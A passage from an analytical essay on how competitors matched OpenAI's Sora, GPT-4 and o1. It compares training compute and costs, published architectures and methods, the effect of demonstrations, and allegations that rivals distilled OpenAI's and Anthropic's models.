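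The high-compute exception is Cosmos, a family of video models that NVIDIA published in January 2025 for developers of robots and self-driving cars. NVIDIA reported using a cluster of 10,000 H100s over three months. If all the chips were busy throughout, the project took 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than GPT-4. But that total covers several models, and none of them appears on Epoch AI's list of training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

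| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $34 million |
| Sora, by Factorial Funds' method | 1.1 to 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $17–43 million |
| Cosmos, whole family | up to 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | up to $43 million |
| Movie Gen | 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to just under 10<sup>25</sup> | $5–16 million |
| Step-Video-T2V | 0.6 to 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $1–2 million |
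| Seaweed-7B | 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $1.3 million |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $0.2 million |

Hu and colleagues disagree, writing that video models cost significantly more to train than text models, but they give no figures. They may be right about models of equal size. Attention takes a lot of computation on long clips, and Movie Gen's design ruled out a shortcut that roughly halves the computation attention needs in language models. Video models still took less computing power in total because developers got competitive results from much smaller models.

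Companies following Sora could also use less compute by aiming for shorter clips. Factorial Funds' method implies that a model of Sora's supposed size trained only on five-second clips would need a twelfth of the compute, or 0.9 to 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A company could therefore compete with Sora on how short clips looked, as Luma did with Dream Machine, without the compute needed for the minute-long videos that had set Sora apart.

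At these prices, the $100 million at the top of Lambert's range for start-ups' funding would have paid for almost three runs of GPT-4's size, so his argument from funding does not establish that the best-funded start-ups' models were small. But funding did limit how many attempts a start-up could afford, which supports another part of his argument. A firm with $100 million would risk a third of its money on one run like GPT-4's, but could repeat a run like Seaweed-7B's about 75 times.

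### Open-Sora 2.0 for $200,000

Open-Sora 2.0, which HPC-AI Tech released in March 2025, has the lowest training cost reported in detail for a model of this kind. It makes clips of up to five seconds, and its developers rate it as comparable to HunyuanVideo and Runway's Gen-3 Alpha. The paper *Open-Sora 2.0* breaks the cost down into three stages. A GPU-day here is one H200 chip running for a day. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory.

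| Training stage | Clips in dataset | GPUs | GPU-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video, 256 pixels | 70 million | 224 | 2,240 | $107,500 |
| Text and image to video, 256 pixels | 10 million | 192 | 384 | $18,400 |
| Text and image to video, 768 pixels | 5 million | 192 | 1,536 | $73,700 |
| Total | | | 4,160 | $199,600 |

The whole sequence would take 20 days. HPC-AI Tech reported that its chips reached 38% of their peak speed in the low-resolution stages and 36% in the high-resolution one. Training therefore required about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (4,160 GPU-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second × about 0.37). This is about 160 times less than the central estimate for GPT-4, and 60 to 330 times less across Epoch AI's interval.

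Much of the saving came from training at low resolution. Most of Movie Gen's compute went to clips at 768 pixels. HPC-AI Tech found that a training step on a 129-frame clip was 40 times slower at 768 pixels than at 256, so it used low-resolution clips to teach the model how things move and raised the resolution only at the end. It also found that a model adapts to the higher resolution more efficiently when given a still image as the first frame, perhaps because training can then focus on the motion.

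The $200,000 is the price of one successful run and leaves out much of what went into the model. HPC-AI Tech initialized its model with parameters from FLUX, an 11-billion-parameter image generator that the German company Black Forest Labs had already trained and published. The finished system still depends on FLUX to produce the opening frame when a user asks for a video from text alone.

Epoch AI counts the training of such a base model as part of a new model's total. It is unclear how much that would add, but Stable Diffusion 3, another leading image model of 2024, took less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. If FLUX took a similar amount, including it could nearly double Open-Sora 2.0's compute, but the total would still be about a hundredth of GPT-4's.

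HPC-AI Tech also trained the model with the autoencoder from Tencent's HunyuanVideo and took the model's two text encoders, which turn prompts into numbers, from earlier projects. All these parts were free to borrow because their developers had published them. Existing vision-language models wrote the captions for the training clips. The price excludes this captioning, as well as collecting, cutting and filtering the video.

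The table also omits experiments. In one, HPC-AI Tech built its own autoencoder that compresses video much more heavily, then spent more time on 160 GPUs adapting the video model to it. The adapted model was faster but worse, and the company ran out of compute before its training had converged.

A company can spend far more on experiments than on training the models it releases. Epoch AI estimates from leaked investor documents that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. Its most expensive final training run of the period, for GPT-4.5, would have cost at most about $1.2 billion, assuming the largest cluster, longest duration and highest hourly price that Epoch AI considers plausible. A follower does not need to repeat all the leader's experiments, but it has to pay for its own failed ones. Catching up therefore cost more than $200,000, although that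 price does show how cheap each further attempt had become by early 2025.

### The cheap step from a language model to a reasoning model

Rivals caught up with o1 about as quickly as with Sora, and training compute may help explain that too. OpenAI built o1 by giving an existing language model further training. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumes this further training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the base model.

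DeepSeek later published the cost of the same step for DeepSeek-R1, which it built from V3, the general language model it had released in December 2024. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that the additional training took 147,000 GPU-hours and cost $294,000, mostly for reinforcement learning. V3 had cost about $5.6 million by the company's account, so the reasoning step added about 5% to the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the step added 18% to the computing power used, from 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for V3 to 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> for R1. DeepSeek's cost figure, like the one for Open-Sora 2.0, excludes earlier research.

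DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 using about as much total compute as Movie Gen and about 30 times as much as Open-Sora 2.0. But DeepSeek had already paid for most of that compute, and needed only a few hundred thousand dollars' more to match o1. This suggests that how quickly a company can catch up depends less on a model's total compute than on how much of it the company still needs. A company that wanted to match GPT-4 in March 2023 had to train a larger base model, which made up nearly the whole cost. To match o1, it could add reasoning to a model it already owned, and a company entering video could save part of the cost by starting from an image generator.

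### How long a follower has to wait

A company that cannot afford a capability today may be able to afford it later, because better methods reduce the compute that a given level of performance requires. If its budget stays the same, the waiting time is

years until affordable = log(compute needed ÷ compute the follower can buy) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

An efficiency gain of three means the same performance takes a third of the compute a year later. The formula uses logarithms because the gains multiply, so two years of threefold gains cut the requirement to a ninth.

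A company that could buy 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in March 2023 would have had slightly more computing power than Seaweed-7B used, but only about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed. Closing that gap would take 2.7 years with threefold yearly gains (log 20 ÷ log 3), or 1.7 years with sixfold gains.

DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check on these rates. It scored above GPT-4 on MMLU with about a sixth of the compute. If efficiency triples each year, the formula predicts that a reduction of that size takes 20 months, and V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4. The agreement is partly luck, because GPT-4's compute is so uncertain, but threefold yearly gains are at least realistic for language models.

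GPT-4's first rivals caught up much sooner, in 9 to 12 months. Closing a twentyfold gap that quickly through efficiency alone would have required 20- to 60-fold gains a year. They were quicker because they used about as much compute as OpenAI had, and in some cases more, instead of waiting until GPT-4's level took less compute to reach. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's total, and Claude 3 Opus 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Both estimates rely on the models' test scores and could be far off. Meta itself reports 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> for Llama 3.1 405B.

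These companies had also started from a smaller gap. According to Epoch AI, Google's PaLM 2 had used 7.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in training by May 2023, a third of GPT-4's total. Anthropic's Claude 2 used 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> that July, and Claude 3 Opus used about four times as much eight months later. Multiplying the yearly efficiency gain by the yearly growth in spending adjusts the formula for growing budgets. If efficiency triples and the budget quadruples each year, the time needed to close a twentyfold gap falls from 2.7 years to 1.2.

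GPT-4's high cost therefore mainly reduced the number of companies that could try to compete, and did not hold back the richest ones for long. Video models cost less, so start-ups such as Luma and Runway could afford to build them, but Google had enough money for either kind of model. Google took three months to respond to Sora and almost nine to respond to GPT-4. Training cost alone cannot easily explain that difference.

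Efficiency gains alone cannot account for the video models that needed the least computing power either. If Sora took 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Open-Sora 2.0 used about 80 times less 13 months after Sora's preview. Threefold yearly gains would need four years to close that gap. But Open-Sora 2.0 makes five-second clips, which by Factorial Funds' method accounts for a factor of twelve. Sixfold yearly gains could cover the remaining factor of about seven in 13 months, as could slower gains combined with the head start from FLUX. If Sora was a smaller model than Factorial Funds assumed, the remaining gap would be smaller too.

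## What was published about how to build a video model

HPC-AI Tech could train Open-Sora 2.0 for $200,000 partly because others had already published its main components and its training method. Any developer that wanted to match Sora could use similar material, although some of it appeared only after the first rivals had caught up.

### How a diffusion transformer makes a video

Developers usually train two networks. They first train an autoencoder to compress video and restore it, then a transformer to turn random noise into compressed video that fits a written description.

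*Open-Sora 2.0* gives enough detail to follow one clip through the process. The clip lasts about five seconds and has 129 frames of 768 by 768 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 228 million numbers in total. The autoencoder, which HPC-AI Tech borrowed from Tencent's HunyuanVideo, keeps the first frame separate and merges each group of four later frames into one, leaving 33 compressed frames. It also replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with one position holding 16 numbers. The compressed clip has 4.9 million numbers, about a forty-seventh of the original.

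The transformer reads this compressed clip as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model reads pieces of words. Each token is a patch of two by two positions, so a compressed frame of 96 by 96 positions becomes 48 by 48 patches:

33 × 48 × 48 = 76,032 tokens

Attention therefore compares about 5.8 billion pairs of tokens. At 256 by 256 pixels, the same clip has 8,448 tokens, a ninth as many, so attention compares one eighty-first as many pairs. The rest of the network's work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which is why the 40-fold slowdown that HPC-AI Tech measured at the higher resolution is between 9-fold and 81-fold.

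HPC-AI Tech experimented with a stronger autoencoder, which compresses video in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. Each compressed position is then a token, which reduces the number of tokens to about 19,000 and the number of token pairs by a factor of 16. Training ran about five times faster and generation more than ten times faster, but the generated clips were worse. The new autoencoder restored video roughly as accurately as Tencent's, so HPC-AI Tech suspects that its compressed form, which stores more numbers at each position, is harder for the main network to learn. Even a developer who knows the whole method may have to find out such things by experiment.

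To train the transformer, the developer takes a compressed clip X<sub>0</sub>, an equally large block of random noise X<sub>1</sub>, and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

X<sub>t</sub> = (1 − t) X<sub>0</sub> + t X<sub>1</sub>

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean clip, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The transformer f receives the mixture, the value of t and the clip's description y. It has to predict the difference between the clip and the noise, which is the direction from one to the other. Flow matching, the version of diffusion training that most recent video models use, minimizes the average squared error of this prediction:

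L = E[ ‖ f(X<sub>t</sub>, t, y) − (X<sub>0</sub> − X<sub>1</sub>) ‖<sup>2</sup> ]

Here E is the average over clips, noise and values of t. HPC-AI Tech prints the formula without the square, but the squared form is standard.

To generate a clip, the model starts with pure noise and moves a short way in the predicted direction, then predicts again from the slightly cleaner result. HPC-AI Tech uses 50 steps in its examples. One large step would not work, because many different clips are consistent with the same noise, so the model's first prediction is a blurred average of them. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the compressed clip back into pixels.

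The model can also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. At each step it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and moves further in the direction in which the two differ:

v = v<sub>without</sub> + g × (v<sub>with</sub> − v<sub>without</sub>)

HPC-AI Tech sets g to 7.5 for text. When a still image also guides the clip, it uses 3 for the image, because strong image guidance makes the whole video static.

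A diffusion transformer works on all the frames together at every step, whereas a language model writes one token after another and can't revise what it has written. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the Sora 2 team says this is one reason diffusion transformers produce better video than models that generate it frame by frame.

### Public sources before Sora

Compression reduced the computation this approach required. Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the best of them would have taken a single GPU of the time between 150 and 1,000 days. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues observed that most of the information in an image is fine detail that people barely notice. They used an autoencoder to remove this detail and trained the diffusion model on what was left. A developer can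 train such an autoencoder once and use it for many generators. The researchers published their trained models, and their method became the basis of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Rombach and colleagues also described a general way to steer the generator with text. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and each layer of the generator uses attention to find the parts of the prompt relevant to each part of the image. Good text encoders were already free to download. Google had published the language model T5, and then in 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Open-Sora 2.0 uses both.

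These image generators still relied on the U-Net, an older type of network that mostly combines each point of an image with its neighbours. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer. They trained 12 models, one for each combination of four network sizes and three patch sizes, and measured quality by FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

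Image quality improved steadily as the network performed more computation on each image. The number of parameters mattered less. Halving the width and height of the patches left the parameter count almost unchanged but produced four times as many tokens, and the images improved. A small model could not make up for its size by taking more denoising steps. In one comparison, the second-largest network used five times as much computation per image as the largest and still had a worse FID (lower is better), at 25.9 compared with 23.7. With prompt-style guidance, the largest model reached an FID of 2.27 on a standard image test, where the previous best diffusion model had scored 3.60.

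Peebles and Xie also used the same training settings for every model size, took most of them from an earlier project, and saw no sudden failures in training. For a firm planning a larger model, this was at least as useful as the finding above. They used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder unchanged and published their code, so anyone could start from a working diffusion transformer more than a year before the Sora preview.

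Extending the diffusion transformer to video was an obvious next step, and others took it before OpenAI showed Sora. Researchers at Stanford and Google described a transformer for video diffusion in December 2023, in a paper that OpenAI cited in its own report on Sora. Another group published Latte, an openly available diffusion transformer for video, in January 2024. Neither group had made anything like Sora's minute-long clips. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Sora as an early diffusion transformer for video and notes that another recent paper had used the combination, but the idea was older than the article suggests.

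### What OpenAI disclosed about Sora

In its technical report on Sora, OpenAI describes how it represented video and shows what the model could do. The report cites 32 earlier papers, which gave readers a guide to the public sources. The table lists what OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld about each part of the system.

| Part of the system | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | OpenAI trained its own, which compresses both time and space | Its design and how strongly it compresses |
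| Patches | Blocks of compressed space and time serve as tokens, and an image counts as a one-frame video | Patch size and number of tokens |
| Main network | A diffusion transformer that predicts clean patches | Number of parameters and layers |
| Clip sizes | Training used clips at their original length, resolution and shape | How OpenAI combined different sizes in training |
| Text | A model wrote detailed captions, and GPT expanded users' prompts | The text encoder and the captioning model |
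| Computing power | Samples at 1, 4 and 32 times a base amount | The base amount and the total |
| Data | Training combined videos and images | Sources, quantity and selection |

OpenAI's most original disclosure was that it trained Sora on clips in their original sizes and shapes. Earlier developers usually cut training clips to a standard length and size, such as four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels. OpenAI compared Sora with a version trained on square crops and found that the second version's videos sometimes left part of the subject outside the frame. Training on original shapes also let the same model make widescreen and vertical video. OpenAI sets the size of a new clip by arranging patches of noise in a grid of that size before denoising begins.

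OpenAI's comparison of video quality at different amounts of computing power was more useful for persuading investors and managers than for planning. OpenAI generated the same scene from the same starting noise at three points in training. Quality rose markedly as the computing power used for training increased from a base amount to 32 times that amount, so rivals could see that a diffusion transformer for video kept improving over at least that range. However, OpenAI gave no scores and did not say how large the base amount was, so rivals could not work out how much computing power to buy.

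*Sora What*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the architecture was the most important thing OpenAI disclosed, but presumes there were other important innovations OpenAI was not talking about. Factorial Funds suspected something similar and thought most of the secret lay in the captioned training data.

Researchers at Lehigh University and Microsoft Research tried to reconstruct Sora but had to guess at many of its parts. They could not tell how the autoencoder handled clips of different shapes, so they described two possible designs. They assumed that Sora used a text encoder like CLIP. They expected that OpenAI had trained its own autoencoder, but advised most researchers to borrow an existing one.

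Some of the missing details hardly mattered. OpenAI said that Sora predicts clean patches, while most earlier diffusion models predicted the noise and Open-Sora 2.0 predicts the difference between the two. Any of these predictions determines the others, given the noisy mixture and t. For example, adding t times the predicted difference to the mixture gives the clean clip. The choice changes how much weight training gives to different noise levels, but a developer that chose differently from OpenAI could still build a good model.

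Other gaps had several workable solutions. One of the papers OpenAI cited describes how to pack images of different sizes into a single training sequence. HPC-AI Tech instead groups clips by resolution and number of frames, then searches for the largest number of clips from each group that its GPUs can process at once. For example, each GPU processes three full-length clips at a time at 256 pixels. Its engineers had to find these numbers for their own machines, so OpenAI's would have been of limited use.

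### How later publications filled the gaps

Other companies published most of the missing details within about a year. Stability AI's paper on Stable Diffusion 3 showed in March 2024 that flow matching worked well with a large transformer. In August, Black Forest Labs, founded by former members of the Stable Diffusion team, released FLUX. In October, Meta published a long paper giving Movie Gen's size, training stages and autoencoder design, but did not release the weights. Tencent published HunyuanVideo's weights and a technical report in December, and Alibaba did the same for Wan 2.1 in early 2025.

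These documents describe remarkably similar systems:

| | Movie Gen | HunyuanVideo | Wan 2.1 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the largest model | 30 billion | 13 billion | 14 billion | 11 billion |
| Autoencoder's compression (time × height × width) | 8 × 8 × 8 | 4 × 8 × 8 | 4 × 8 × 8 | 4 × 8 × 8 |
| Patch size | 1 × 2 × 2 | 1 × 2 × 2 | 1 × 2 × 2 | 1 × 2 × 2 |
| Training method | Flow matching | Flow matching | Flow matching | Flow matching |
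| Text encoders | Three, including a version of CLIP | A multimodal language model and CLIP | A multilingual T5 | T5 and CLIP |
| Weights published | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The similarity extends to the number of layers. Open-Sora 2.0 has FLUX's layout, with 19 layers that process text and video separately followed by 38 that process them together. HunyuanVideo has 20 of the first kind and 40 of the second. All three networks have the same internal width and the same number of attention heads (parts of a layer that each make their own comparisons between tokens). For HunyuanVideo, Tencent had evidently adopted the layout of FLUX, an image generator that was only four months old.

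Meta instead based Movie Gen's main network on its own language model, Llama 3, with a few changes to suit diffusion. Movie Gen's autoencoder also compressed time twice as strongly as the others, reducing the 256 frames of a 16-second clip at 16 frames per second to 32. The clip then had 32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 tokens, slightly fewer than Open-Sora 2.0 needs for five seconds. Meta could not have learned from OpenAI's report which compression rate to choose, and StepFun chose an even higher one for Step-Video-T2V, merging blocks of 16 by 16 pixels.

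The Open-Sora Team observed that video developers were converging on similar architectures and training techniques. Hu and colleagues see this as part of a longer pattern, in which video models usually inherit the core of an image model and add a way to handle time. They list HunyuanVideo and Wan as the video successors of Peebles and Xie's diffusion transformer. This supports Lambert's guess that Sora's competitors were running very similar systems, but only for companies that published their designs, because developers with unusual methods may have kept them secret.

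The firms that caught up first disclosed much less about their models than Meta and Tencent later did. When Kuaishou launched Kling, it said the model was a diffusion transformer with an in-house autoencoder. Luma described Dream Machine as a transformer trained directly on video. Both descriptions fit the common design.

Google, Kuaishou and Luma had shown their models by mid-June 2024. FLUX, the Movie Gen paper and HunyuanVideo's autoencoder came later, so none of them helped with the first matches. For those, the companies could use only their own research and what was public by the spring. The later releases did help developers of cheap and open-weight models such as Open-Sora 2.0.

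HPC-AI Tech's earlier versions show how far a small team could get with the method alone. It released the first Open-Sora in March 2024, about a month after the Sora preview, with code for the whole process. The model's clips were only about two seconds long and well below Sora's quality. On VBench, a set of automatic tests of video quality, HPC-AI Tech reports that Open-Sora 1.2 was still 4.52 percentage points behind OpenAI's Sora. Version 2.0 reduced the gap to 0.69 points in March 2025, after the company had gained access to FLUX and Tencent's autoencoder and trained on better data.

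### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI became more secretive about its language models as they became commercial products. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, contrasts GPT-3's long research paper with GPT-4's less complete report. What OpenAI has published about later models is scattered across safety documents, launch posts and product pages.

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then refined with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. All of this was standard by 2023. OpenAI withheld the rest, citing both competition and safety.

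The most informative part of the report concerns prediction. Before a very large run, a developer can't afford to try many settings at full size, so OpenAI developed methods whose results on small models would carry over to large ones. It measured loss, the average error in predicting the next token, and fitted a curve to the small runs:

L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

C is training compute, b is a negative number, and c is the error that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve in most of the difficulty groups it tested. The formula came from published research, but OpenAI did not explain the engineering that let it predict GPT-4's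 results so reliably from small runs.

OpenAI's disclosures about Sora and GPT-4 are more alike than the usual explanation implies. For both models, OpenAI named a type of network that outsiders already knew, but withheld the number of parameters, the contents of the training data and the total compute. It also showed that quality rose with compute, without giving absolute figures. The GPT-4 graphs show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own, and the Sora clips are labeled with multiples of an undisclosed base amount. Sora's report describes more of the design, especially how video is turned into tokens. Language model developers needed that kind of information less, because methods for turning text into tokens were already well established.

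OpenAI disclosed less about o1's method than about either of the others. It said in its announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to reason, and that o1 did better with more of this training and more time to think. The graphs again had no absolute scale. OpenAI printed a few complete chains of thought as examples but did not explain what it rewarded or how it trained the model. Outsiders had several theories, including that o1 searched through many possible lines of reasoning, as chess programs search through moves, and that a second model graded each step.

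On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies published methods that worked without either. DeepSeek described how it trained DeepSeek-R1, and Moonshot AI described Kimi k1.5, which solved 77.5% of the 2024 AIME problems. DeepSeek first trained its general model V3 with reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. The model earned a reward when a program found its final answer correct, and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The share of AIME problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

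The method compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. DeepSeek samples a group of answers and gives each one a score:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model has no difference to learn from, so the problems have to suit its ability.

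DeepSeek also reported that it had tried tree search and step-by-step grading without success. Moonshot said its simpler method needed neither. These reports saved later developers from spending months on the theories that had followed o1's announcement. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced a small version of DeepSeek's result on a number puzzle for about $30 of computing.

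But DeepSeek and Moonshot had caught up with o1 before they published their methods. DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview two months before it published, when no complete method was public. The two companies already had some parts of the method, including DeepSeek's own technique of comparing answers within a group, which dated from February 2024. OpenAI's secrecy about how to combine these parts delayed the two companies by four months at most.

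### The objection that language models were documented too

Publication was probably not the main reason that Sora's capabilities spread faster than GPT-4's, because almost as much had been published about how to build a language model. By March 2023 outsiders could read the GPT-3 paper, detailed studies of how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, and OpenAI's 2022 paper on training with human feedback. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of language models, with its weights available to researchers. Rethink Priorities had already concluded that a lack of published insights was not a serious obstacle for developers following GPT-3.

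A rival could match GPT-4 without whatever architecture OpenAI had withheld. Unconfirmed reports described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Meta deliberately chose an ordinary transformer without that feature for Llama 3.1 405B, which matched GPT-4. Meta needed more practical knowledge that papers on architecture do little to provide, such as how to keep training on 16,384 GPUs despite 466 interruptions in one 54-day period.

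The GPT-4 case therefore shows that a well-documented method does not guarantee a short lag, and the o1 case shows that a lag can be short without a published method. Publication can still shorten a lag by sparing followers some experiments. OpenAI's Sora report probably saved them less work than the older papers had. Rivals would have had good reason to guess the architecture even if OpenAI had kept it secret, because Peebles helped lead the Sora project. The report mainly confirmed that a known design would work at a scale few had tried.

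Published components may explain more of the difference than published methods, because a trained component also saves computing power. The largest model in the first LLaMA family had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than 3% of the estimate for GPT-4. Even if a company could have built directly on LLaMA, it would still have needed nearly all of the computing power to train a model on GPT-4's scale.

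The image model FLUX was already as large as a competitive video model needed to be. DeepSeek had an even better starting point for R1, because it had already used most of the compute to train V3. These head starts fit the three cases better than the disclosure records do, but V3 was DeepSeek's own work and FLUX came too late for the first companies to follow in video. In the spring of 2024, Google could build on its own image generators, and smaller firms could download Stable Diffusion. Kuaishou and Luma have not said whether they started from an image model, so it is unclear how much this advantage contributed to the four-month lag.

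## What rivals could learn from demonstrations, outputs and hired staff

Google, Kuaishou and Luma caught up with Sora before the most useful papers and components appeared. They may still have learned from OpenAI in other ways. A company can watch a rival's demonstration, collect the outputs of its model or hire the people who built it.

### What the Sora preview changed

A demonstration reduces a rival's risk of spending money on something impossible. Suppose a video model would cost $5 million to build and be worth $20 million if it worked. A firm that gives the method a 20% chance of working expects to get $4 million back, so it stays out. If a rival's demonstration raises that estimate to 60%, the expected return rises to $12 million and the project is worth funding at the same cost.

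Before OpenAI previewed Sora, video developers disagreed about what was holding them back. Pika's founder, Guo Wenjing, thought it was the method. TMTPost's *AI-powered Video Generation Startup Pika Founder not Intimidated by OpenAI's* quotes her, apparently from before the preview, as saying that video had no well-grounded algorithm and that a shortage of GPUs was not the problem.

Shengshu, the Beijing start-up behind the video generator Vidu, had a suitable method but little computing power. Its chief scientist, Zhu Jun, leads a Tsinghua University group that submitted a paper on a similar design two months before Peebles and Xie published the diffusion transformer. In an interview summarized in ChinAI's *Can Chinese companies keep up with Sora?*, Zhu said that limited resources had kept Shengshu working mainly on images and clips of a few seconds.

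Sora settled Guo's doubt about the method, but Shengshu still had to guess how much computing power it needed. Shengshu's chief executive, Tang Jiayu, cited an industry estimate of about 10,000 NVIDIA A-series chips. If he meant A100s, their combined peak speed equals that of about 3,200 H100s, roughly half as many as Meta later used for Movie Gen.

Shengshu presented Vidu on 27 April 2024, 72 days after the Sora preview. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Startup Unveils AI Video Software to Rival OpenAI’s Sora* (2024), Zhu said at the event that Sora had made his team "even more determined" to continue its own research. Vidu's clips had reportedly grown from 4 seconds in February to 16 seconds, still about a quarter of the length of Sora's. An analyst quoted in the article also considered Sora far ahead in variety and richness.

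Luma is the clearest case of a company that changed its plans. It had turned from 3D models to video in late 2023, according to KrASIA's *Luma AI draws Saudi backing to pivot toward multimodal foundation models*. A profile by AIM Research says that the preview persuaded Luma that larger video models would work, and that the company then greatly expanded its effort. The profile also says that Dream Machine took four and a half to six months to develop. It was released on 12 June, so work began between mid-December and late January, before the preview.

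Other reactions are harder to interpret because they came from companies that had products to sell and reason to sound confident. Guo told TMTPost that Pika was preparing to "benchmark against Sora", and Runway's chief executive posted "Game on" on the day of the preview, as Fortune (2024) reported.

ByteDance told the South China Morning Post that its video tool Boximator still had "a big gap" to the leading models (*AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance*). The newspaper's source said that senior figures saw AI as a battle ByteDance had to win. *Sora's Surge* (Shan, 2024) applies this remark to catching up with Sora, but the source was talking about AI in general.

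The demonstration effect also applies to o1. The Korea Times (2025) reported that ByteDance's chief executive told staff the company had noticed the change in technical direction after o1 but followed too slowly. DeepSeek saw the same announcement and followed much faster, so a demonstration evidently helps most when a firm is ready to act on it.

GPT-4 probably removed less doubt among developers about what would work than Sora or o1 did. After GPT-3 and ChatGPT, many developers already believed that larger language models would be better, and a demonstration does not lower the cost of training one. This may partly explain why rivals took longer to match GPT-4, although nobody has measured how uncertain developers were before each announcement.

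### What a rival can learn from an output

A question and GPT-4's answer make a complete training example. A rival's model learns to predict the words of the answer, just as it learns from human writing. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford collected 52,000 such examples from an older OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train Alpaca, a small chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA.

Distillation of this kind has limits. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters at first judged these models about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's style but improved little on tasks the examples did not cover. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than collecting more answers.

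For reasoning models, the most useful part of an output is the chain of thought. The answer to an AIME problem is a single whole number, which teaches a model very little about how to find it. When DeepSeek published R1, it reported that a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model it had trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems. A version trained on worked solutions from R1 solved 72.6%. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary of its reasoning, so rivals could not collect the full reasoning to train on.

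A video clip and its prompt also make a training example, but a less valuable one. The follower gets the finished pixels but not the predictions the model made at each level of noise, or the longer prompt that GPT wrote from the user's request. Real footage also provides pixels, without the generator's mistakes. But generated clips come with a description, and a developer can request scenes that are rare in real footage. They are therefore more useful for refining a model than for teaching it how the world looks and moves.

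The three OpenAI models differed in how much of their output rivals could collect, which makes for a natural experiment.

| Model | Outputs available to rivals | First comparable demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | Sample clips only, until December 2024 | 89 days |
| GPT-4 | Full answers from the first day | 267 days |
| o1-preview | Answers and summaries of the reasoning from the first day | 69 days |

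The first companies to match Sora could study the clips OpenAI had published, but these were far too few to train a video model. If distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, had been the main reason for short lags, Sora should have been the hardest model to match and GPT-4 the easiest.

Keeping Sora closed protected its outputs, but an April 2026 analysis from Fudan University argues that the delayed release also gave competitors time to gain ground.

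### The distillation allegations

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. It did not publish the evidence. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer service. Testers had also found that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but a model can learn that from ChatGPT answers posted on the web.

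In material published with its *Nature* paper that September, DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train V3 would have contained some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure of this, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

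The American laboratories made more detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a memo that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used disguised third-party services to get around its access restrictions. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it identified the companies from IP addresses, account data and information from industry partners.

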